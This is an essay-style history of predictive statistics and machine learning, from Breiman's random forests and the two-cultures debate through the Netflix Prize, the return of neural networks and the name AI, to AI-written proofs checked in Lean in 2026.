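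Others besides Breiman invented decision trees. Jones's chapter follows four routes to the method in the 1970s: a data-driven statistician, a machine learning expert with large data sets, social scientists unhappy with existing statistics, and a physicist who was mostly interested in computers and ended up in a statistics department. The last description fits Jerome Friedman, Tukey's co-author, who wrote the standard 1984 book on trees with Breiman and two others. Because the method had several separate origins, Breiman's taste alone cannot explain its spread.

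### From a tree to a forest

Decision trees are unstable, which matters more for explanation than for prediction. Breiman found that removing 2 or 3 per cent of the cases at random could produce quite a different tree with almost the same error rate. This should worry anyone who wants to learn what causes trial delays, because a slightly different set of records might have produced a tree that suggested another cause. Someone who only wants good predictions can grow many different trees and combine their results by majority vote.

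Suppose five trees are each right 70 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when at least three of them are:

- exactly three right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309
- exactly four right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360
- all five right: 0.7⁵ = 0.168

If five trees are each right 70 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time. The gain depends on that independence. If all five give the same answer on half the cases and are independent on the rest, the majority is right only about 77 per cent of the time, and if they always agree, voting doesn't improve accuracy at all.

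An ensemble combines the outputs of many models into one prediction. Bagging, Breiman's first method for building one, grows each tree on a different sample so that the trees differ. The program draws ten days at random from the original ten, putting each back before the next draw, so some days appear more than once and about a third do not appear at all. It grows a tree on that sample, repeats the process, and combines the trees' predictions by vote.

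Bagged trees can still be too alike. If temperature is the best variable to split on first in almost every sample, almost every tree will begin with it and share the mistakes it causes. A random forest limits each split to a few randomly chosen variables, so some trees have to begin with wind or humidity instead.

In Breiman's tests, a single tree misclassified 12.4 per cent of printed letters, while a forest misclassified 3.4 per cent. On handwritten ZIP codes, the error fell from 17.1 to 6.2 per cent, though a neural network tailored to those digits reached 5.1 per cent. On diabetes records, the gain was only about one percentage point. Forests also handled data that older methods could not, such as 4,682 gene measurements on just 81 samples.

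Breiman gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and he gave forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. Anyone can print out every question in every tree of a forest, but the Colorado judges could not have done much with a hundred trees that disagreed about District N.

### The two cultures

By 2001 Breiman was ready to tell his profession that it had the wrong priorities. He pictured nature as a box that takes in measurements, *x*, and puts out a response, *y*. Statisticians in what he called the data modeling culture begin by assuming what is in the box, and often they assume this:

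*y* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*ₘ*x*ₘ + *ε*

Each *b* is a number to estimate from the data, and *ε* is random noise. The statistician then treats the estimates as facts about the world. If *y* is salary and one of the *x*s records gender, for instance, the statistician takes a *b* for gender that clearly differs from zero as proof of discrimination. Breiman had seen colleagues accept such a study without checking whether salaries followed the formula. People in the algorithmic culture look for any function *f* for which *f*(*x*) comes close to *y* on new cases, without trying to model the process that produces *y*. Breiman guessed that 98 per cent of statisticians belonged to the first culture and 2 per cent to the second.

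He also argued that formulas explain less than they seem to. An analyst choosing the best five of thirty variables has about 140,000 possible sets. Many fit the data almost equally well but imply different answers about which variables matter.

Bradic and Zhu (2021), in *Comments on Leo Breiman's paper "Statistical Modeling"*, recall the profession responding to Breiman's article with "slight optimism, some skepticism, and plenty of disbelief". Some of the disbelief had grounds other than conservatism. David Cox, the most eminent of the critics whose replies appeared alongside the article, accepted that a black box might be best for short-term economic forecasts or flood warnings. But people often need predictions for conditions unlike those in the data, such as how many cancers a 10 per cent cut in medical X-rays would prevent. Cox thought these predictions required some understanding of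 the underlying process. Bradley Efron of Stanford remarked that the post office is happy with any method that reads addresses correctly, while most statistical surveys are meant to identify causes. Twenty years later, Kass, in *The Two Cultures*, still objected that Breiman had mistaken one component of science for the whole.

Bruce Hoadley's reply is the most useful for Jones's question. Hoadley worked at Fair, Isaac, a credit-scoring company whose engineers had judged their formulas since the 1960s by how well they performed on test samples, without claiming that the formulas were true. They still kept the formulas readable, because clients insisted on it and lawyers and regulators sometimes had to approve them. One of Hoadley's scorecards slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman's friends in medical statistics likewise told him that doctors would choose a formula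 they could interpret over a more accurate random forest. These people had much the same techniques as everyone else but chose differently, which supports Jones's view that the techniques alone do not explain the change in values.

Breiman fits the label "instrumentalist" only loosely. He wanted accuracy first and information about nature second, but he thought an accurate model was the better source of that information. His example used the records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom had died. Predicting that everyone would survive gives an error rate of 20.6 per cent. Logistic regression, the standard formula in medicine, lowered this to 17.4 per cent, and a forest lowered it to 12.3 per cent. To find out which variables the forest relied on, Breiman shuffled the values of one variable at a time among the patients and measured how much the error rose. Two variables stood out, and neither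 was among the three most important in the logistic regression.

Hooker and Mentch (2021), in *Bridging Breiman's Brook*, advise against this shuffling test. Shuffling patients' heights but not their weights produces tall people who weigh as much as toddlers, and the forest's errors on such people mean little. The problem is worst when variables are closely related, as Breiman's two were. Breiman had a further check, though, in which a forest that used either variable alone had an error rate of only 14.3 per cent. Hooker and Mentch also find that the two cultures have largely merged, with statisticians adopting forests and working out the mathematics of how uncertain the forests' predictions are.

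### Pearl's objection

The computer scientist Judea Pearl thinks Breiman divided the two cultures in the wrong place. In *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"* (2020), Pearl argues that both cultures only describe data, one readably and the other not, and that neither shows what would happen if someone intervened.

Suppose doctors give a drug to 100 patients, 80 of them severely ill, and withhold it from another 100, of whom only 20 are severely ill. The drug lowers the death rate from 50 to 40 per cent among severe cases and from 10 to 5 per cent among mild ones. Of the treated patients, 33 die (32 severe cases and 1 mild), compared with 18 of the untreated (10 severe and 8 mild). A program that uses only whether a patient took the drug will correctly predict more deaths among those who did. An insurer can use that prediction, but if a hospital stopped giving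 the drug because of it, more patients would die.

Recording severity would solve the problem here, but the analyst has to know that severity influences the prescription and not the other way round, and the table of deaths does not contain that information. Pearl's rule is that people need experimental data, or assumptions that stand in for it, to answer a question about interventions. More records of the same kind or a better algorithm cannot replace these.

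Pearl nevertheless concedes a good deal to Breiman. He accepts that once researchers have used a causal model to decide which quantities to estimate, they can safely estimate them with an algorithm they can't interpret. In the exchange that follows Pearl's essay, Ying Nian Wu, a statistician at UCLA, recalls once asking Breiman to choose between the predictive and generative approaches. Surprisingly, Breiman preferred the generative approach, in which researchers model how the data arise.

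### Data mining

Jones mentions Pearl only in a footnote, as an example of resistance, and spends more time on people who had little interest in the dispute. By the late 1980s, companies, laboratories and intelligence agencies had collected far more data than they could analyse. Usama Fayyad, a leading researcher, wrote in 1998 that a large data store was close to being a "write-only, data tomb". The movement that set out to analyse this data in the early 1990s called itself data mining or, more formally, knowledge discovery in databases.

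Jones describes data mining as pattern recognition "applied and rebranded". It is the first of several cases in this history where familiar methods gained money and attention under a new name. Its tools came from pattern recognition, other parts of AI and the work of statisticians like Breiman and Tukey. The name also led statisticians to argue over what belonged to their field. Emanuel Parzen, another of Breiman's respondents, maintained that data mining was a special case of statistical modelling. John Chambers of Bell Labs had warned in 1993 that statistics was limiting its own influence by looking inward.

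But rebranding was only part of the change, as Jones's own account of computer memory shows. Researchers had designed most learning algorithms for data that fitted in a computer's memory, where a program can go over the cases many times. Reading from a disk is far slower. If one pass through a company's records takes an hour, a procedure that needs a thousand passes takes about six weeks. Data miners had to find methods that needed only a few passes.

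One example is Apriori, an algorithm from the 1990s that Jones has written about separately. Suppose a shop with 10,000 products wants to know which pairs customers often buy together. There are about 50 million possible pairs, too many for a computer of the time to track comfortably. But a pair cannot be common unless both its products are, so the program first reads the records to count single products. If only 300 of them sell often enough, it reads the records a second time and counts just the 44,850 pairs they can form. The shop may learn that people who buy charcoal also buy paper plates, and it can use that to decide where to shelve the plates without knowing why people buy both.

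### The Netflix Prize

In October 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, offered a million dollars to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings 10 per cent more accurately than its own system. It released about 100 million ratings, from one to five stars, by some 480,000 customers. The contest measured error by squaring each miss, averaging the squares and taking the square root, so a miss of two stars counted four times as much as a miss of one. Netflix's system had an error of 0.9525, so the target was 0.8572.

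More than 40,000 teams entered, according to Netflix. BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, a merger of three former rivals, won in 2009 with a score of 0.8567, which reduced the typical error by less than a tenth of a star. Popular Science's *Netflix Awards $1 Million Prize For Improved Recommendations Engine* (2009) gives the improvement as 10.06 per cent and reports that another team matched the score 20 minutes too late.

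The winning entry was a very large ensemble of predictors. Töscher, Jahrer and Bell (2009), in *The BigChaos Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize*, list 101 predictors from one of the three original teams. They had stopped trying to make each predictor as good as possible, because "only the RMSE of the ensemble counts" (RMSE is the contest's measure of error). They trained some models past their individual best, which made them worse alone but more useful in combination. One input was the share of a customer's rated films that had a number in the title, which they could use without a theory of why it mattered. The method for blending the predictors was based on decision trees, according to TechRadar's *Netflix pays $1m for better recommendations*.

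Jones considers the Netflix Prize the most famous example of ensembles making prediction more prestigious than interpretation, and he believes it prepared people to accept neural networks again after 2012. Netflix never implemented the winning entry, which complicates the example. The company had already adopted two methods from an earlier prize-winning blend of 107. Techdirt's *Why Netflix Never Implemented The Algorithm That Won The Netflix $1 Million* identifies the two methods as matrix factorization and restricted Boltzmann machines, a type of neural network. Matrix factorization describes each film and each customer by a short list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the lists match.

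Netflix never used the final blend of "hundreds of predictive models". It said in a statement quoted by The Next Web (2012) that the extra accuracy "did not seem to justify the engineering effort". Customers were also moving from DVDs to streaming, where predicting star ratings mattered less. The company did not cite opacity as a reason. The episode is therefore good evidence that engineers no longer minded models they couldn't interpret, but it does little to show that the most accurate model gets chosen outside a contest.

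### Speech recognition and "the unreasonable effectiveness of data"

Breiman listed speech recognition among the problems he had worked on as a consultant. Xiaochang Li's *Divination Engines* (2026) covers its history. In *Natural language processing, artificial intelligence, and algorithms with Xiaochang Li*, Shepherd introduces Li's subject as the origins of language processing by computer and the way corporations like IBM "leaned into predictive algorithms".

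From the 1970s, a group at IBM under Frederick Jelinek treated speech recognition as a search for the most probable words, without trying to reproduce how people understand them. Suppose a recording fits "mine tickets" three times as well as "nine tickets", but "nine tickets" appears ninety times as often in a large collection of text. The program multiplies each phrase's fit by its frequency, which gives 3 for "mine tickets" and 90 for "nine tickets", so it chooses "nine tickets" without needing a rule about where a possessive pronoun can appear.

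Speech researchers came to favor prediction as they gave up rules of grammar and pronunciation that linguists had written by hand, whereas Breiman's opponents already worked from data. The speech work took place inside a large computer company, while Breiman's route to prediction began with consulting contracts. The same preference arose in two very different settings, which makes the change harder to attribute to statistics alone.

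In 2009, three Google researchers, Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira, gave this attitude its best-known slogan with their essay "The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data". Physicists had long marvelled at how well elegant equations describe elementary particles. The three researchers thought that language and other human matters might never have such equations, and that people who study them should "embrace complexity" and rely on data.

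Jones sees a similarity to his own profession in this. Historians of science also spent decades arguing against physics as the model for all knowledge and for paying attention to particular things. But he is uneasy about where the similarity leads. Data scientists promised to treat people as individuals instead of as members of crude categories, and in his judgment their algorithms have often strengthened discrimination by race, sex and class. Testing on unseen cases does little to prevent this. If a bank's past loan officers turned down good applicants from one neighbourhood, a program that learns to predict their decisions will turn down such applicants too, and each refusal will count as correct when the program is tested on other cases from the same files.

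## Neural networks and the return of the name AI, 2012 to 2026

Researchers who had accepted random forests and the blended predictors of the Netflix Prize no longer expected to understand their best models. Jones argued in 2018 that this change of attitude let neural networks come back. A generation earlier, researchers had held the networks' inscrutability heavily against them. He wrote that their renaissance from about 2012 "rests squarely on the legitimation of such ensemble models", but he gave the idea one sentence and cited nobody who had changed their mind. The usual explanation for the comeback is a 2012 image contest, cheap graphics processors and larger data sets, not a change of attitude.

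### Training the inner layers

The technical work behind the revival began long before 2012. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a paper in *Nature* on back-propagation, a method for training the inner layers of neural networks, which researchers had struggled with in the 1960s.

Rosenblatt's units were either on or off, so a slight change to an inner weight usually left the output unchanged and gave no information about what to adjust. Back-propagation needs units that respond smoothly. Suppose an input of 1 passes through a weight of 0.5 to an inner unit, and then through a weight of 0.4 to the output. The output is 0.2, but the right answer is 1. Raising the second weight by 0.01 would raise the output by 0.005, because the inner unit is sending 0.5. Raising the first weight by 0.01 would raise the output by only 0.004, because the second weight passes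 on four-tenths of any change. The program raises both, the second a little more. If it adds 0.32 to the first and 0.4 to the second, the output rises to about 0.66, and the program repeats the calculation from there.

In a large network, the program works backward from the output one layer at a time, reusing each layer's results for the layer before it. In a single pass, it can find which way to adjust each of millions of weights. Units in real networks also apply a nonlinear function to the signal they pass on, because without it several layers could compute no more than one.

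Bell Labs used the method to read handwritten digits, with samples from the US Postal Service. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, describes the project in *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM. In 1996 NCR built the Bell Labs software into its commercial cheque readers, twenty-eight years after Jacob Rabinow wrote that nobody had seriously asked for a machine that could program itself. Despite this commercial use, neural networks stayed marginal until the 2010s. An early sign of change came in 2009, when Hinton and two students spent a few months at Microsoft and matched a speech recognition system that a large company had taken more than a decade to develop.

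### The 2012 image contest

In the ImageNet contest, programs had five guesses to name the main object in a photograph from a list of 1,000 categories. Hinton's students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a network they had built with him, now known as AlexNet. Rivals had spent years refining specialized programs. All five of AlexNet's guesses were wrong on 15.3 per cent of the test photographs, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up.

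Both the data and the hardware mattered to AlexNet, which learned from about 1.2 million labelled photographs. Training on that many photographs required an enormous number of simple multiplications, and graphics processors, made for video games, could do many of them at once at low cost.

The AlexNet paper by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton also contains better evidence for Jones's argument than he offered himself. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, and the runner-up averaged several classifiers too. The paper cites Breiman's random forests and the Netflix Prize as proof that combining models reduces errors. Training many large networks took a lot of computation, so the team used a less demanding approximation called dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in some layers each time the network sees a photograph. The program in effect trains a slightly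 different network every time, and the finished network behaves roughly like an average of them.

By 2012, nobody in this contest had to give up a readable model to adopt a neural network, because the main alternative was already unreadable. That fits Jones's claim well. But the paper's single network failed on only 18.2 per cent, so most of the improvement came from the network rather than from averaging. Data and processors explain why neural networks had become so accurate, which is compatible with Jones's explanation of why accuracy was enough to win people over.

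Jones's phrase "rests squarely" is still too strong. Banks were using neural networks to read cheques before Breiman published random forests, and speech researchers at IBM had preferred prediction to explanation since the 1970s. Ensembles were one of several methods through which people came to accept opaque models. Jones's sentence would be safer if it said that ensembles removed an objection.

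### Who brought the old name back

In his 2024 slides, a year after the book, Wiggins describes neural networks as triumphing first as "deep learning" and then being "rebranded as 'AI' ~2015". He does not name who rebranded them.

Haigh's *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, in Communications of the ACM, gives the fullest explanation of why companies and researchers avoided the name AI. After the market for expert systems collapsed at the end of the 1980s, companies stopped using the words "artificial intelligence" and continued to sell software built on if-then rules as "business logic". Neural network researchers stayed away because symbolic AI still dominated the field's main association. In 2011 Michael Wooldridge, who was chairing the main European AI conference, invited machine learning specialists to join its programme committee, but few were interested.

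The computer industry usually invents new names for old ideas, as it did with data mining, but in this case people attached an old name to new methods. Haigh is convinced that popular culture is the reason. "Machine learning" and "large language model" sound technical, but everyone knows artificial intelligence from films and novels. He thinks the name made predictions of superhuman machines plausible to investors and the public, and he points to a small group of men who founded or funded AI companies, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk.

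This is a reasonable account of who gained from the name, but Haigh cites no document that records anyone deciding to change it. His evidence is less direct than McCarthy's recollections of choosing the phrase in 1955. The timing is also imprecise. IBM was already selling Watson, its quiz-playing system, as AI in 2011. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and OpenAI started in December 2015, which fits Wiggins's date, whereas Haigh places the revival of the name in the 2020s. Companies probably adopted the name first, and professors followed over several years.

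Wiggins and Jones (2023) use "data science" to show what people can gain from a name. The term "data scientist" is usually credited to DJ Patil and Jeff Hammerbacher, who used it for a new job in companies such as Facebook, where Hammerbacher had led the data team. In industry, "data science" came to mean statistics and machine learning plus the software engineering needed to build products. Academics used the term more broadly, to include cleaning data and explaining results. Wiggins and Jones decline to pick a definition. They write that the quarrels over the term are about "who has authority" in dealing with data, and about who gets the money from companies, universities and governments.

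A university with funds for ten posts in data science would let the statistics department choose the new professors and set the courses if it took the term to mean applied statistics, or the computer science department if it took the term to mean machine learning. Statisticians had expected this rivalry. Jones describes a workshop that the US National Science Foundation funded in 2002, which led to calls for statistics to change drastically before rival disciplines took over the analysis of data. But Breiman thought the resulting report was "a step into the past".

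Wiggins and Jones think the name had substance and that there were good reasons for the excitement. Speech recognition had improved greatly, and biologists who could read whole genomes suddenly had more data than they knew how to analyse. Much the same is true of "AI" after 2012. The methods had improved, and the name helped determine who would profit from the improvement.

### Haigh's account of a change from within

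Haigh's history of the methods challenges Jones more seriously than his history of the name does. Haigh agrees with Jones that mainstream AI drew nothing from statistics from the 1960s to the 1980s. But he says AI researchers adopted probability themselves, before neural networks revived and largely independently of them.

The AI boom of the 1980s collapsed, and attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 to a low in about 1999. As the older approaches lost prestige, researchers tried others. Rodney Brooks, who took over MIT's AI laboratory in 1997, built robots that reacted directly to their surroundings instead of planning inside a symbolic model of them. Other researchers bred programs by recombining the most successful parts of earlier ones.

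Judea Pearl, who later criticized Breiman, was first known for his work on heuristic search, the technique behind the Logic Theorist. By the mid-1980s he was working on Bayesian networks, which connect beliefs by probabilities. An expert system for cars might hold the rule that dim headlights mean a low battery, whereas a Bayesian network would store probabilities. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 cars have a low battery, and that 90 of those 100 and 45 of the other 900 have dim headlights. Of the 135 cars with dim headlights, 90 have a low battery, so the program puts the chance of a low battery at two in three. If a user then adds that the bulbs are old, which would also explain the dimness, the program lowers its estimate.

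Pearl's book on probabilistic reasoning came out in 1988. Stuart Russell, another AI researcher, recalled that leading figures from both the logical and the neural network camps adopted the approach within a few years. Russell and Peter Norvig covered a range of approaches in their 1995 textbook but emphasized probabilistic methods, and only one of its 27 chapters was about neural networks. The book became the standard text for undergraduates around the world. Norvig later co-wrote "The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" at Google, and its title became one of the best-known slogans for learning from data.

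Neural network specialists, meanwhile, had their own conference from 1987, and by the 2010s it was much larger than the main American AI meeting. Haigh writes that until recently people were more likely to promote neural networks as machine learning, deep learning or big data than as AI.

This shows that AI researchers did not simply write rules until 2012 and then get replaced by outsiders with data. Most of Jones's argument still holds, partly because Pearl's turn to probability was not a turn to instrumentalism. In the kind of Bayesian network he wanted, human experts decide which things influence which, and the program can justify a conclusion by pointing to those connections. Pearl has dismissed current systems as "just fitting a curve to data". The systems now called AI descend mainly from the tradition he dismissed. Haigh himself places that tradition's revival largely outside the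 elite AI laboratories, citing Mendon-Plasek on the separate pattern recognition community.

"Outside" is also ambiguous here. Hinton trained in AI as well as psychology, at Edinburgh, and was teaching at Carnegie Mellon, one of the three leading American AI centres, when the back-propagation paper came out. He was an outsider to symbolic AI but hardly to AI as a whole. Jones allowed for this in his 2018 essay by listing parts of AI among the sources of the predictive style. The people Haigh adds to the story complicate the idea of a takeover, mostly by making the border between the two sides harder to draw.

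### Could it have gone otherwise?

Wiggins and Jones wrote their history with a political purpose. They argue that people chose to build data-driven systems as they are and can choose differently. Their best example is a 1974 bill from Senator Sam Ervin, who had chaired the Watergate committee. It would have given Americans control over personal data held by companies as well as by the government. The bill had support from both parties, but businesses fought it, and the Privacy Act that Congress passed covered only the federal government. Wiggins and Jones write that companies' free use of personal data then "came to seem a natural state of affairs".

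They describe the future as a contest among corporate power, state power and "people power" that none of the three wins permanently. Their remedies include regulation, stronger antitrust enforcement, organizing by technology workers, and playing companies off against one another.

In *How Everything Became Data*, a review for *The Nation*, Tarnoff (2023) thinks this is only partly true. People always choose within constraints and incentives, and he wanted much more in the book about how capitalism and empire set them. Without that, he argues, the past looks like a series of free decisions, and readers will underestimate how much they would have to change to get a different future. Wiggins and Jones's remedies, which rebalance three kinds of power, may be enough if the harm comes from new technology running ahead of shared values, but they will leave the cause in place if it comes from capitalism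 and racism.

Jones had given a partial answer some months earlier, when Hendrix interviewed him and Wiggins. Asked about advertising and venture capital, Jones said that ChatGPT had needed lax rules about privacy and about using whatever was on the web. It had also needed a form of company, distinctive to American law, that could plausibly spend so much on one product, and a great deal of badly paid labour around the world. These are the kind of structures Tarnoff has in mind, but legislatures can change the laws involved, and Jones stressed that there is "nothing eternal" about any of these structures.

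The reply shows that Jones does not think history changes without resistance, but it does not settle how hard the rewriting would be. Either side can cite Ervin's bill. It reached Congress with wide support, which shows that the alternative was real, but the businesses that profited from personal data were strong enough to stop it, much as Tarnoff would expect.

Lepore (2023) raises a different worry in *The Data Delusion*, her review of the book for *The New Yorker*. She imagines all knowledge in a filing cabinet with drawers for mysteries, facts, numbers and data, and the book covers the last two. Her complaint is less with the authors than with a culture that looks to data for every answer. She notes that they share this complaint, since they write that data science "at its most hubristic" presents itself as a master discipline. She also recalls that in the 1950s the Ford Foundation moved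 its funding away from philosophy and political theory because it considered them "pre-scientific".

Intelligence agencies paid for data storage and much of pattern recognition, but Lepore goes further than the history supports when she writes that spies developed the tools behind Netflix's recommendations and Google's searches. Breiman came to decision trees partly through work on air pollution and chlorine, and Netflix got its best methods from a public contest.

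### Jones on language models

Language models are neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Jones has argued for using them critically. George Washington University announced his talk there in March 2025 under the title "Beyond Rejection, Beyond Adulation". The abstract described the models as "full of bias, hallucinations and environmental externalities" and raised the question of how scholars could use them without giving up academic values.

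GW Today's *A Delicate Balance* (2025) reports that Jones, in the talk, called the new AI "a valorization of all that is most interestingly human". The abstract helps explain what he meant. People expect computers to be good with numbers, but these systems became famous for poems, stories and legal briefs, which belong to the humanities. He wanted humanists to use that attention, but warned them against becoming useful only as prompt writers. He preferred to ask how technical methods could serve the liberal arts. He also expected serious disruption in work ranging from essay grading to signals intelligence at the NSA.

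Jones's view is milder than that of an American Historical Association handout (2023) that calls AI "never intelligent". The association prepared the handout for a congressional briefing that Jones moderated, and it does not state his position. By 2026 he was teaching a course at Princeton that treats generative AI as a question of labour, knowledge and practice. He told Bordonaro that generative AI does not itself produce surveillance law, a distinction that keeps responsibility with the people who write the law.

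### Learned proofs and a rule-based checker

In 2026 learned models began proving open theorems in large numbers, and mathematicians came to rely on a symbolic program more than before. If data had simply displaced symbols, symbolic programs should have mattered less as learned models improved. Jones has not used mathematics to test this larger story.

That program is Lean, a language in which people or machines can write definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. A small program called the kernel checks every proof and accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules that people wrote. The kernel doesn't learn from examples. This is like checking the Logic Theorist's short proof line by line. Translating a research paper into Lean used to take enormous effort, but Taylor (2026) writes in *Lean for the working mathematician* that AI now lets mathematicians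 do it for their own papers.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by one of its models. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) write in *On mass-produced math* that the manuscripts covered 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems the company had set the model, and that 63 per cent of the 372 were fully solved. According to the Xena project's post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with Lean code. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, none of them with Lean code, because of a sign error.

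Newell and Simon would have recognized the division of labour between choosing steps and checking them. A learned model now chooses the steps without anyone having to write down how. Data displaced the hand-written heuristics, which Simon regarded as the intelligent part, but the explicit rules of inference remain. Haigh had argued that language models only fake reasoning, citing puzzles that ChatGPT got wrong in about 2024, but the 2026 proofs refute that conclusion.

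The models have begun to write the symbolic programs too. AI agents proved very good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel, so its developers wanted a checker that was itself proved sound. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura 2026) describes one, con-leche, which Anthropic's Claude wrote and proved consistent under the close supervision of the programmer Joachim Breitner. The proof rules out programming mistakes in con-leche's own code, assuming that set theory is consistent. But a bug in the compiler or other software that con-leche needs to run could still let a false proof through. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, since the same bug is very unlikely to affect both versions. In November 2026 an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, settling perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. In *Riemann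 con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that people rushing to check the proof used con-leche.

Lean also changes the trade-off that Breiman presented. His readers had to choose between a random forest that predicted well and a formula they could understand. With Lean, a mathematician can treat the model that found a proof as a black box and still require a justification for each line of the proof. The mathematician is then an instrumentalist about the model but not about the theorem, a combination that Jones's contrast between predictive utility and truth does not obviously account for.

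People still have to check that a statement written in Lean means what the person who posed the problem intended, because the kernel can establish only that the proof fits the statement. Xena also advises readers to run some tests on AI-written code before relying on it. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, are sympathetic to putting the whole subject into Lean but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

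Mathematics is also unusual because people can state its rules completely. A bank can't build a kernel to check whether its machine has read a shaky 7 correctly, because nobody can write down what makes a mark a 7. The bank can only compare the machine's answers with people's, as Munson did in the 1960s, and count the mistakes.
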